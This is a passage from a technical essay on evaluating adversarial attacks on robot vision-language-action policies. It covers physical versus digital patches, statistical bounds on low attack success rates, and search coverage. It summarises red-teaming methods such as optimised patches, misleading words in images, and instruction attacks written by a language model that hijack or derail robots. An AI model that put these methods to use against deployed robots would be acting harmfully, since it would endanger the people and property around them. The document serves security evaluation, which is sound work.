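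Yang and colleagues say that the attack kept about 82% of its effect on the real robot, a figure they get by dividing the percentage-point fall in success on hardware by the fall in simulation. But success on hardware was lower even without the attack. With no sphere present, π0 succeeded in 60.2% of rollouts on the robot, compared with 75.8% on the same five tasks in the simulator's easy mode. Relative ASR takes this difference into account, and it was slightly higher on the robot (53% against 51% for π0, and 59% against 54% for RDT), so by that measure the attack lost none of its strength.

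### What changes outside the simulator

A digital test often pastes the patch into the same pixels of every image, but a physical patch has to be printed and filmed. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and lamps and shadows change the colours the camera records. Even a small loss of contrast could stop an attack with a sharp threshold, such as DRIFT. Attackers can prepare for this by varying the patch's appearance during optimisation. Yang and colleagues randomly changed the contrast by up to 20%, along with the brightness, size and rotation. If an evaluator skips this step and gets a low rate on hardware, the patch may just have been too sensitive to such changes.

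A pasted patch also covers whatever is behind it, sometimes including the robot's own arm. On a real table, the arm passes in front of the patch and hides it, and a moving camera may lose sight of it. In simulated tests by Yang and colleagues, a sphere with a radius of 5 cm did less damage than one with a radius of 3 cm, which they attributed to the larger sphere often extending beyond the edge of the picture. The front-facing board in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* avoided most of these problems, so the paper's results apply to a well-placed patch.

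The number of cameras that see the object makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues measured this in simulation, again in easy mode:

| Cameras that see the sphere | Fall in π0's success rate (points) | Fall in RDT's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 39.9 | 32.3 |
| Two | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| One | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Top camera only | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Wrist cameras only | 21.3 | 17.9 |

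An evaluator who put the sphere where only the top camera could see it would have measured less than half the effect. Conversely, both hardware tests of OpenVLA used a single camera, so a robot with a second, unobstructed view might have been less affected by the same patches.

Whether the robot recovers from a mistake depends partly on the attack. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks* reports that an older attack, UPA, pushed the simulated arm off course only briefly, and the arm typically recovered. The paper's own patch kept pushing the arm away as it began to return. This patch was less effective on the Spatial suite, where the movements were short and left room to correct small errors. On the Long suite, errors built up until time ran out.

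*When Robots Obey the Patch* suggests that real robots have an advantage over simulated ones because trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy partly make up for bad decisions. This is plausible, but the paper uses it to explain a gap between its "simulated" and "physical" results, both of which came from the simulator. In the paper's few runs with a patch in front of a real robot, across three tasks, the robot failed every time.

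An attack's success rate can also be higher on hardware than in simulation, so an evaluator can't treat the simulated rate as an upper limit. A real workspace is usually messier than a simulated one, and a policy that already fails often may be easier to disrupt. The simulator that Yang and colleagues used has a hard mode with random lighting, varied materials and irrelevant objects. In easy mode, the sphere cut π0's task success rate from 75.1% to 36.4%, a relative ASR of 52%. In hard mode, it cut the task success rate from 35.4% to 1.9%, a relative ASR of 95%. A real object can also physically block the arm, whereas Liu and colleagues' simulated patches had no solid surface for the arm to hit.

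### Are digital attacks too unrealistic to matter?

A near-100% attack success rate in simulation doesn't prove that someone could sabotage a real robot with a printer, because a patch pasted into the camera images can have colours and a fixed position that no sticker could match. A factory owner would therefore be partly right to argue that only the rates from printed patches matter, since nobody is going to paste pixels into their robot's camera images, and that the robot is safe enough if those rates are low.

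The attack success rates measured on physical robots aren't low. They range from 43% to over 90%, though without controls for clutter. A low rate in a future test might only reflect a limited search, since researchers usually search for a patch in simulation and try only the finished one on the hardware. A determined attacker with a similar arm could print dozens of versions, try them under the factory's lighting and keep the best. Wang and colleagues measured their 43% without adapting the patch this way.

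An attacker who breaks into the robot's network may be able to digitally change the camera images before they reach the policy. The pasted patch is the realistic test for that threat.

I would put more weight on a thorough digital attack that fails than on a single printed patch that fails. The digital attacker has more freedom and can search for much longer, so their failure rules out more. It still can't replace a hardware test, since real conditions can make a policy more fragile. Each kind of test answers a different question for somebody who wants to deploy a robot:

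| Test | Question it helps to answer | What a low rate leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack in simulation | Could someone with the weights find a patch that stops this policy? | Better searches, and conditions missing from the simulator |
| Attack through the policy's outputs | Could someone who can query the policy, but not see its weights, find one? | More queries, and attackers who have the weights |
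| Patch transferred from another model | Would a patch made on a public model also stop ours? | Other source models and positions, and any attacker who can query ours |
| Printed patch on the robot | Does this patch work with our cameras, lighting and tasks? | Better prints and positions |

If a company fine-tuned its policy from a public model, attackers may have something close enough to white-box access even if the company keeps its own weights secret. A patch made on OpenVLA, whose weights anyone can download, cut the task success of the OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75%. White-box results may therefore matter to such a company as well as results for transferred patches.

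## How many trials a low rate needs

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 attacked rollouts can therefore only put an upper limit on the patch's true attack success rate (ASR), not conclude that it is zero. This limit depends on how many rollouts they ran and how much those rollouts had in common.

### No successes at all

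Suppose the attack succeeds with the same probability p in every rollout, and the rollouts are independent. The chance of no successes in n rollouts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives a shortcut: p is roughly 3/n.

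| Rollouts, none successful | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The robot learning survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) gives the same formula for a robot that has not yet failed.

The 95% confidence means that if evaluators always use this formula, their limit will be lower than the true rate in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular patch's true rate is below the limit, since that probability also depends on what we believed about the patch before the test.

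It takes 299 rollouts without a successful attack to bring the upper limit on the attack success rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) assumes one minute per rollout when estimating what hardware tests require. At that speed, the two tests would take about 5 hours and 50 hours, not counting repairs.

### One or more successes

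Many people learn to calculate a 95% interval with the normal approximation, where p̂ is the observed rate:

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If p̂ is zero, the square root is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the evaluator ran 5 rollouts or 5,000. The formula estimates uncertainty from how much the outcomes vary, so it gives zero uncertainty when every rollout has the same outcome.

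Resampling has the same problem. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways of turning robot actions into tokens, estimates the uncertainty of a success rate by drawing 10,000 samples with replacement from the recorded episodes. This is reasonable when the episodes include both successes and failures. But if every attack failed, every sample would contain only failures, and the interval would again have no width.

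Wilson's interval avoids this by considering each possible true rate in turn. It keeps the rates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, using the standard error that the possible rate itself implies. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

(2np̂ + z² ± z·√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the evaluator saw k successes, its upper end is the true rate at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. When k is zero, the lower end is zero. These are the three intervals for 100 rollouts:

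| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

For no successes, the Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of 3.6%, while the earlier table gave 3.0%. The interval is two-sided, so it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the earlier limit is one-sided and puts the whole 5% at the top. The two conventions are easy to mix up, as Gao and colleagues' examples show. For 20 successes in 20 rollouts, they give an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate and a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate. The second limit implies a failure rate of up to 16.8% because it is two-sided.

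The claim that an attack succeeds "at most 3% of the time" needs only a one-sided limit. The evaluator should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided limit before the test and state the choice with the result. For zero successes I would use the exact formula, because the one-sided Wilson limit is too low. After 100 rollouts it gives 2.6%, but an attack with a true rate just above that has about a 7% chance of producing no successes, more than the 5% that a 95% limit should allow.

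### What the limit means for a robot in use

If the true rate is exactly at the 3% limit, an attack is likely to succeed at least once when the robot meets the patch many times. The chance of at least one success in the next 100 exposures is 95%, because we chose the limit as the rate at which 100 attacks in a row would all fail only 5% of the time. Over the next 10 exposures, the chance is 26%.

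These figures are the worst rates that the test hasn't ruled out, not forecasts. An owner who wants a strong assurance still has to plan for them. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that the chance of any attack succeeding in the next 100 exposures is at most 5%. By the best-of-k formula, the true rate has to be below about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 rollouts without a successful attack, or about 58 for every future exposure.

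### Rollouts that have something in common

So far every rollout has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues explain in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) that this requires that the outcome of one rollout not influence another and that conditions not drift during the test, for example because the light changes at sunset.

Drift can change results drastically. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts. After somebody reorganised the lab, it succeeded in none of 8 from the same starting conditions. A change that can disable a policy could presumably also disable a printed patch, and an evaluator who didn't notice the change might conclude that the policy was robust.

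Even under stable conditions, rollouts come in groups that share a task, a starting state, a patch or a checkpoint (a trained version of the policy). Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting conditions. Both policies always succeeded from three of these conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. For each of those four conditions, you could predict most of the results from the first one, so each policy's 25 rollouts provide much less information about new starting conditions than 25 rollouts from different starts would.

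A standard correction from survey sampling estimates how many independent rollouts the data are worth. If there are n rollouts in groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10 tasks, 10 rollouts per task and ρ = 0.3, this is 100 / 3.7, or about 27. Putting 27 into the formula for zero successes raises the upper limit from 3.0% to about 10.5%. Spreading the same 100 rollouts over more tasks helps a great deal:

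| Correlation within a task | Limit with 10 tasks, 10 rollouts each | Limit with 50 tasks, 2 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 5.8% |

Running more rollouts on the same 10 tasks soon stops helping. With 50 rollouts per task and a correlation of 0.3 between rollouts on the same task, the 500 rollouts give about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is still 9.0%.

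When there are zero successes, the correction is only a rule of thumb, because the exact limit depends on how the attack's chance of success varies between tasks. A correlation of 0.3 could arise if the attack works about 37% of the time in a quarter of tasks and never in the rest, which gives a limit of 9.6%. If the chance varies smoothly between tasks, following a beta distribution, the limit is about 6.8%. The 10.5% limit is somewhat cautious in both cases.

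A bigger difficulty is that the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test in which every attack failed. The outcomes are all the same, so the evaluator can't tell whether they agree more within a task than between tasks. The evaluator can borrow a value from a test where the attack sometimes works, such as one with a larger patch, though the correlation might be different there. Otherwise they can report the limit for several correlations, as in the table.

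Whether to treat tasks as groups depends on the claim. If the owner's robot will only ever do these 10 tasks, equally often, the evaluator has tested every task that matters, and the 3.0% limit is valid for the average over them even if some are more vulnerable than others. The correction is needed for claims about tasks in general, of which the 10 are a sample. *Beyond Reconstruction* pools 500 episodes from the 10 tasks in each LIBERO suite and treats them as separate outcomes. That is fine for describing performance on those 10 tasks, but the resulting interval would be too narrow for new ones.

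For a token policy that repeats itself exactly, a hundred simulated rollouts with the same start and patch may provide no more evidence than one. Trials also form dependent groups when nobody resets the scene between them. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, robots do one job after another, and each job starts with the scene as the previous jobs left it. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that standard corrections for grouped data can be unreliable with only a few runs.

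### A hundred rollouts of one patch

An evaluator who makes one patch and runs it 100 times has tested only one attack. If the patch never succeeds, they can say that it works at most 3.0% of the time in conditions like those of the test, but they have learned very little about the method that produced it.

To make claims about the method, we have to count patches. Call a patch "working" if it makes the policy fail in at least half of rollouts. If none of n patches works, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of working patches is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95% for one patch, 63% for three and 26% for ten. The number of patches matters in practice because UADA's results on π0.5 varied so much between random seeds that one of three patches probably caused nearly all the failures.

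A policy retrained with a different random seed may respond differently to the patch, and rollouts of one checkpoint also can't show how much retrained versions vary. For robot tests in general, Gao and colleagues distinguish variation in execution, which repeated trials measure, from variation in training, which repeated training runs measure.

An evaluator with time for 100 rollouts can test ten patches ten times each, which gives a better idea of what the method can do, or one patch 100 times, which gives a more precise rate for that patch. In simulation, where rollouts are easy to run, I would make many patches first and then test the best ones with many rollouts each.

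### Comparing attacked rollouts with clean ones

Relative ASR needs more rollouts than a simple count of attack successes, because it depends on the ratio of two uncertain numbers, the attacked and clean success rates. Abuelsamen recommends working out the uncertainty of such ratios on a logarithmic scale. If the two sets of rollouts are independent and contain k₁ and k₂ successes, with success rates s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately:

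√((1 − s₁)/k₁ + (1 − s₂)/k₂)

The two invented policies compared earlier both had a relative ASR of about 5%, with 100 clean and 100 attacked rollouts each. For the policy that fell from 95 successes to 90, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about −3% to 12%. For the policy that fell from 60 to 57, it runs from −20% to 25%, so we learn very little about whether the attack had any effect.

The 3/n rule doesn't work for a relative ASR of zero. If a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 clean rollouts and 60 of 100 attacked ones, the one-sided upper limit on its relative ASR is about 17%, but the rule would give 3%. The rule does work if the evaluator attacks only the starting states where the clean rollout succeeded and the policy still succeeds from all of them. In this example, that leaves 60 rollouts and a limit of 4.9%, assuming the policy's clean successes are repeatable.

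Clean and attacked rollouts should share starting states. If they don't, a difference in difficulty can hide the attack's effect. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test, an evaluator who by chance used the difficult starts for clean rollouts and the easy ones for attacked rollouts could have found that the policy did better under attack. The researchers make the same point about comparing two policies, and suggest using image overlays or marks on the table to put objects back in the same places.

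Starting the clean and attacked rollouts from the same states can also make the result more precise. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 clean rollouts and 50 of 100 attacked ones. If the starting states are unrelated, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 16% of the time even if the attack had no effect. If each clean rollout shares its starting state with an attacked one, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If 10 pairs succeeded clean and failed under attack, and none did the reverse, the p-value is 0.002. If 25 pairs succeeded clean and failed under attack, and 15 did the reverse, the p-value is 0.15, almost the same as without pairing. Pairing helps most when the starting state largely determines the outcome.

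Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rates with the usual statistical power, assuming that the paired outcomes differ 30% of the time. He notes that the literature doesn't report this figure. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. According to Gao and colleagues, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent rollouts per policy.

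On a real robot, the evaluator should also alternate clean and attacked rollouts within a session, so that any drift affects both. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person judging the rollouts not know which policy is running. That is hard when only one condition has a bright patch on the table. It is easier when comparing an optimised patch with an ordinary one, as long as nobody tells the judge which is which.

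### Picking the best of several attacks

An evaluator looking for the strongest attack usually tries several and reports the one with the highest attack success rate. That measured rate tends to be higher than the attack's true rate, because luck partly determines which attack scores highest.

Suppose 20 attacks each truly succeed 5% of the time, and the evaluator gives each one 20 rollouts. A single attack has a 7.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. The chance that at least one of the 20 attacks succeeds that often is 1 − 0.9245^20, or about 79%. So the evaluator will usually report a best ASR of at least 15%, which is three times the true rate of every attack. The reported best ASR is therefore not a valid lower bound on the policy's susceptibility.

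Choosing the best attack separately for each starting state makes the problem worse. If the evaluator runs each of the 20 attacks once from every start and counts a start as vulnerable when any attack works, about 64% of starts will look vulnerable, even though no attack works more than 5% of the time from any start.

The solution is to rerun the selected attack in fresh rollouts and report only those results. These rollouts should begin from new starting states, because the attack may have been selected because it suited the old ones. Gao and colleagues warn of a similar bias when developers repeatedly use test data to choose between checkpoints.

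A short first round can also miss good attacks. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of no successes in 20 rollouts, so the evaluator might drop it. The evaluator should therefore keep several candidates after the first round.

If none of the 20 attacks succeeds in any of its 20 rollouts, the evaluator has 400 rollouts without a success and might report an upper limit of 0.7% on the success rate. That limit applies to the average of the 20 attacks. An attacker would use the best attack, which was tried only 20 times, so the upper limit on its success rate is 13.9%.

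### What robot researchers do and recommend

Most robot tests are too small to support a claim of a very low ASR. Vincent and colleagues say that researchers commonly evaluate policies with fewer than 50 rollouts. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on methods for controlling robot hands, of which 89 reported tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 didn't report the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the median was 15 trials and the most common number was 10. If an attack failed in all 15 rollouts, the upper limit on the ASR would be 18%.

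Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real rollouts for each task and condition, which is enough to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points even in the worst case, a true rate near 50%. For disturbances such as a change of lighting, he suggests 40 rollouts to rank them roughly by the damage they do, and 101 with the disturbance and 101 without it before claiming that a particular disturbance does any damage. He acknowledges that nobody has run the full protocol. He also reports that a team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 rollouts on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. If no attacks succeeded, the upper limits on the attack success rate would be 5.8% for 50 rollouts and 1.5% for 200.

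Several researchers prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior belief about the rate and update it with the data. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 rollouts. Starting from a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, they find an 11% probability that the second policy is better. With the same percentages and ten times as many rollouts, there would be almost no doubt that the first is better, so they ask researchers to report counts as well as percentages.

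For zero successes in 100 rollouts, a uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.9%, almost the same as the earlier limit. The forecast under this prior is a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100 exposures, whereas the 95% figure above was a worst case. These results depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% and lowers the limit to about 1.9%. An evaluator who knows that similar policies have failed under similar patches could justify a prior that gives a higher limit.

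Vincent and colleagues suggest a tighter bound than Clopper–Pearson, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the limit. They applied it to an ice-pouring policy that had succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, and obtained a lower limit of 64.1% on its success rate. The method has its stated coverage, but after 100 failed attacks out of 100, the upper limit on the ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 3.0%, depending on the random number, and would be exactly 0% one time in 20. I would use the Clopper–Pearson limit when every attack fails, since a reader could easily mistake a lucky draw for evidence.

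Some general-purpose methods give intervals that are too wide. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) mentions Hoeffding's inequality as a way to get an interval that is valid for any number of trials. It works for any score between 0 and 1, but when all 100 attacks fail, it gives an upper limit of 12.2%, four times the exact limit.

That paper mainly examines how to add many simulated rollouts to a few real ones without assuming the simulator is accurate. Pooling them would be a mistake because simulated and real results can differ widely. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated rollouts and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. He reports that correcting the simulated results with paired real ones can reduce the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when the two agree closely, but doesn't reduce it when they are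 unrelated. Thousands of simulated failures therefore can't make ten hardware rollouts equivalent to a large hardware test.

### Stopping early

The limits above assume that the evaluator chose the number of rollouts in advance. Suppose they want to show that an attack's ASR is below 5%. They plan 59 rollouts, which is enough if the attack never succeeds. It succeeds once, so they continue to 93, which is enough with one success. If there is a second success by then, they continue to 124. Each stage would be a valid test if it were the only one planned. But with three chances to pass, the probability of concluding that the ASR is below 5% when it is exactly 5% rises from about 5% to about 9%, and it would rise further if they kept going.

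Sequential tests let evaluators check results as they arrive, using a stricter standard at each check so that the total chance of error stays at 5%. Gao and colleagues describe one for comparing two policies with 10 to 50 trials each. It needed up to 32% fewer trials for the same accuracy. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that reflect partial progress on a task. Abuelsamen reports that a test of this kind cut hardware trials by about 45%, and that in one case 18 graded trials established a difference that took 80 trials when scored only as success or failure.

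Partial scores could be useful in attack tests too. If the patch never makes the robot drop the bowl but regularly pushes the gripper two centimetres off course, the evaluator has a reason to keep searching even though the ASR is zero.

The equivalent tool for a single rate is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops. Abuelsamen advises reporting one instead of the ordinary interval whenever a test ends early. *HolidayFactory 1.0* points out that sequential tests also have to account for rollouts that depend on each other.

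### Attacks that were not in the sample

Vincent and colleagues note that their bounds are valid only for the environment the samples came from. Likewise, the formulas in this section apply only to rollouts like those in the test, with the patches the evaluator used. More rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't extend it to other patches or environments.

An evaluator could try to cover the remaining attacks by testing patches drawn at random from all those the threat model permits. If each patch either always works or never does, a hundred random patches without a success would show that at most 3.0% of the permitted patches work, but an attacker needs only one that does.

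If EDPA had failed in all 1,200 of Tae and Lee's rollouts on π0.5, and the rollouts had been independent, the upper limit on its success rate would have been 0.25%. DRIFT patches would still have made the policy fail.

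## How much of the attack space was searched

To interpret a low attack success rate (ASR), a reader also needs to know the test's attack coverage, meaning which parts of the threat model the evaluator searched and how hard.

### The axes of coverage

A test can be broad in one respect and narrow in another, so it helps to describe its coverage along separate axes:

- Input changed: for instance the camera image or the instruction.
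- Attacker's goal: any failure, or one particular behaviour.
- Access: the policy's weights, only its outputs, or neither.
- Perturbation budget: how much the attacker may change.
- Timing: once at the start of a rollout, throughout it, or at a chosen moment.
- Search method: random sampling, gradients, trial and error, or a language model that writes candidates.
- Effort: how many steps, queries, restarts and separate patches the search used.
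- Tasks and environments: where the evaluator tried the attack.

Timing is easy to overlook. A sticker on the table stays in view for the whole rollout, while an attacker inside the robot's network could wait until the gripper is about to close. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted language-model jailbreaks to VLAs in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*. According to *VLA-RISK*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, they showed that text added once, at the start of a rollout, can give an attacker full control of the robot's actions for a long time afterwards. A test that only rewords instructions to make tasks fail would miss this attack, which has a different goal and uses a different search method.

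Suppose an evaluator attacks a warehouse robot in 900 rollouts and never succeeds. Here are the results by input and access:

| Input changed | Random changes | Search using outputs only | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | not tested |
| Instruction | 0 of 300 | not tested | not tested |
| Robot's state | not tested | not tested | not tested |

If the rollouts are independent, each zero puts an upper limit of 1.0% on the attack's success rate in that cell. The six empty cells have no such limit, so an attacker who has the weights and can change the camera image might succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

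Someone with the weights can do everything that someone with only the outputs can, so a success in the middle column would show that the policy is also vulnerable in the right-hand column. A zero in one column doesn't show that the policy is robust in the other. A policy that withstood every white-box attack would also withstand every black-box one, but a zero in the right-hand column doesn't prove that it withstands every white-box attack, because the search may have followed unhelpful gradients and missed attacks that work.

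Nobody can test every cell in the grid. Even three settings on each of the eight axes would give 6,561 cells, and 300 rollouts per cell would total almost two million.

### Fixed disturbances and searches for the worst case

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) disturbs many inputs but does not search for the most damaging disturbance to any of them. It applies 22 kinds of disturbance to the camera image, instruction, robot state, motor commands and scene. Each kind is tested at three strengths on 40 LIBERO tasks with five seeds, which makes 22 × 3 × 40 × 5 = 13,200 disturbed rollouts per policy. With seven policies and the clean runs, the total is 93,800 rollouts. π0.5 did best, but its success rate fell from 97.0% on clean runs to 62.7% on disturbed ones.

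Chen and colleagues fixed the types and strengths of the disturbances in advance and drew the details at random, so they did not search for π0.5's weak points. The 62.7% is an average over their particular mix of 22 disturbances, of which ten affect the camera image and only two affect the scene.

Some of the drop may also have another cause. A policy called TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its clean success rate under motion blur, whether the blur was mild, medium or strong. Perhaps even mild blur makes this policy lose about a third of its successes and stronger blur does no further harm, but something else in the disturbed runs might be responsible. Running the same code with the blur set to zero would show which explanation is right.

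*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer inputs but searches for the worst case. It changes the orientation of objects, the position and strength of a spotlight, or the place on the table where an ordinary picture lies. The search needs only the policy's outputs. It draws ten settings from a bell curve, runs the policy with each, and shifts the curve towards the settings that did the most damage. It repeats this up to 50 times. The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites:

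| Policy and change | No change | Random settings | Worst settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, object orientation | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| OpenVLA, lighting | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA, picture on the table | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |
| π0.5, object orientation | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| π0.5, lighting | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| π0.5, picture on the table | 4% | 12% | 46% |

On the Long suite, OpenVLA failed 98%, 89% and 90% of the time in the worst settings, an average of 92%, but it fails 46.3% of the time there without any change.

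Testing π0.5 only at random orientations would have understated the worst failure rate found by 51 percentage points. The damaging orientations seem to occupy a small part of the space. When Liu and colleagues made the final bell curve ten times as wide, π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial suite dropped from 98% to 18%, the same rate as with random settings.

The search could rotate objects into any orientation, and some orientations might make the task impossible for any policy. Such orientations probably don't explain all the failures, since π0.5's worst-case failure rate under rotation fell from 85.8% to 56.8% after retraining on the scenes the search found.

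*VLA-RISK* does a little searching. It puts misleading words into the camera image, such as "open" on a drawer that the robot should close, or gives the robot impossible instructions. For the instructions, GPT-5 writes a small pool of variants, each changing at most a tenth of the original text, and the researchers keep the ones that work best. The benchmark has 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes, split between robot manipulation, tasks that require interpreting an indirect request, and driving. Each combination of domain and attack type has between 64 and 600 episodes. The main manipulation results are for OpenVLA only, so they don't show how π0 would do on the same tasks.

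*VLA-RISK* also calculates ASR in two ways. For words in the image, it uses relative ASR. For impossible instructions, it divides the attacked success rate by the clean one, on the grounds that the robot shouldn't carry out such instructions. When the instructions asked for impossible spatial arrangements, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 82% to 71%, which the paper reports as an ASR of 86.6%. The relative ASR would be 13.4%. By the paper's measure, a policy that ignored its instructions would have an ASR of 100%, while one that failed whenever the wording was unusual would have an ASR of 0%. The paper concludes that attacks through instructions (64.0% on average) are more damaging than attacks through images (38.9%), but these averages measure different things.

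Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a more open-ended method to search wording alone. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, they gave the language model GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short task description, and asked it for instructions that would be hard for the robot to understand. The full method then tries these instructions on the robot and feeds the ones it failed on back to GPT-4o as examples in the next request. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76.0% with the standard instruction to 30.8% with the new ones. This test left out the feedback step because the first batch of instructions had already lowered the success rate so much. A longer search might well have lowered it further.

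The 30.8% is an average over many instructions, but an attacker could use the worst one every time. In tests on the CALVIN benchmark, the robot never succeeded when told to "Grip the handle gently and pull it towards yourself", a reasonable way to ask it to open a drawer. For lifting a red block from the table, even the worst instruction worked 58% of the time. Karnik and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find every way a robot can fail.

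None of these four evaluations used the policy's weights to search for an attack, and they mainly measured whether the original task succeeded. A policy that did well on all of them could still be vulnerable to white-box attacks, or to an attacker trying to cause one particular behaviour.

### Curves of success against budget and effort

An evaluator can check how hard they searched by plotting the attack's success against its budget. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes such a curve for π0.5. The attacker has the policy's weights and can slightly change every pixel the policy sees. Each time the policy plans its next five actions, the attack adjusts the image in 40 small steps. An "endpoint" version tries to push the resulting actions away from the normal ones, while a "flow-aware" version also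 tries to disturb the steps by which π0.5 refines noise into actions.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell when each pixel could change by one, two or three of 255 brightness levels:

| Task in the Spatial suite | Attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Endpoint | 17 | 87 | 98 |
| Task 1 | Flow-aware | 38 | 91 | 98 |
| Task 2 | Endpoint | 0 | 22 | not reported |
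| Task 2 | Flow-aware | 2 | 35 | not reported |
| Task 3 | Endpoint | 0 | 43 | not reported |
| Task 3 | Flow-aware | 5 | 47 | not reported |

At one brightness level, the endpoint attack had no effect on success in tasks 2 and 3. One more level cut success by 22 and 43 points. DRIFT showed a similar jump at its own threshold. An evaluator who tested only one level would have measured no effect and seen no sign of the drop at the next.

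At one level, the robot still finished the tasks, but the attack already moved π0.5's planned actions by between a third and a half as much as it did at two levels. Recording the change in the actions as well as the ASR can reveal effects like this.

On task 1, random noise and an older attack called CW-L2 had no effect at three levels where both newer attacks almost always succeeded. The policy, task and limit on how much each pixel could change were the same, so the failures came from how the attacks searched. Pan and colleagues explain that CW-L2 penalizes large changes, which kept its changes too small to have an effect.

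The experiment covers one policy and three tasks, with eight or nine seeds per condition. The paper reports three trials per seed, but its results for individual seeds are multiples of 0.2, which fits five trials better, so the number of rollouts is uncertain. The difference between zero and 98 points is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

The other useful curve plots success against effort, such as the number of optimisation steps or queries to the policy. In earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, the flow-aware attack lowered success by only about 7 points when it used three steps instead of 40, even at larger budgets. In the *Eva-VLA* search for bad object orientations, π0.5's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose from 18% at the start to 93% after 40 rounds. If the curve is still rising when the search ends, the evaluator stopped too soon.

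### When the curve goes flat

A flat curve could mean that the search has found nearly the best attack or that it is stuck. A stuck search may keep trying small variations of one mediocre attack, or its gradient may have vanished. *Eva-VLA* stops a search automatically when improvement levels off, which saves computing time but does not distinguish between the two cases.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the search method matters. The study compared three methods of finding simulated scenes that make VLAs fail, giving each 3,200 rollouts. The scenes were varied through 25 numbers that describe object positions, the camera, lighting and colours. The first method sampled scenes at random near the normal one. The second searched for the highest failure rate, and its scenes tended to cluster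 around a few configurations. The third, Q-DEG, also rewarded variety by sorting scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal response to the first image and favouring failures in cells where it had found few before.

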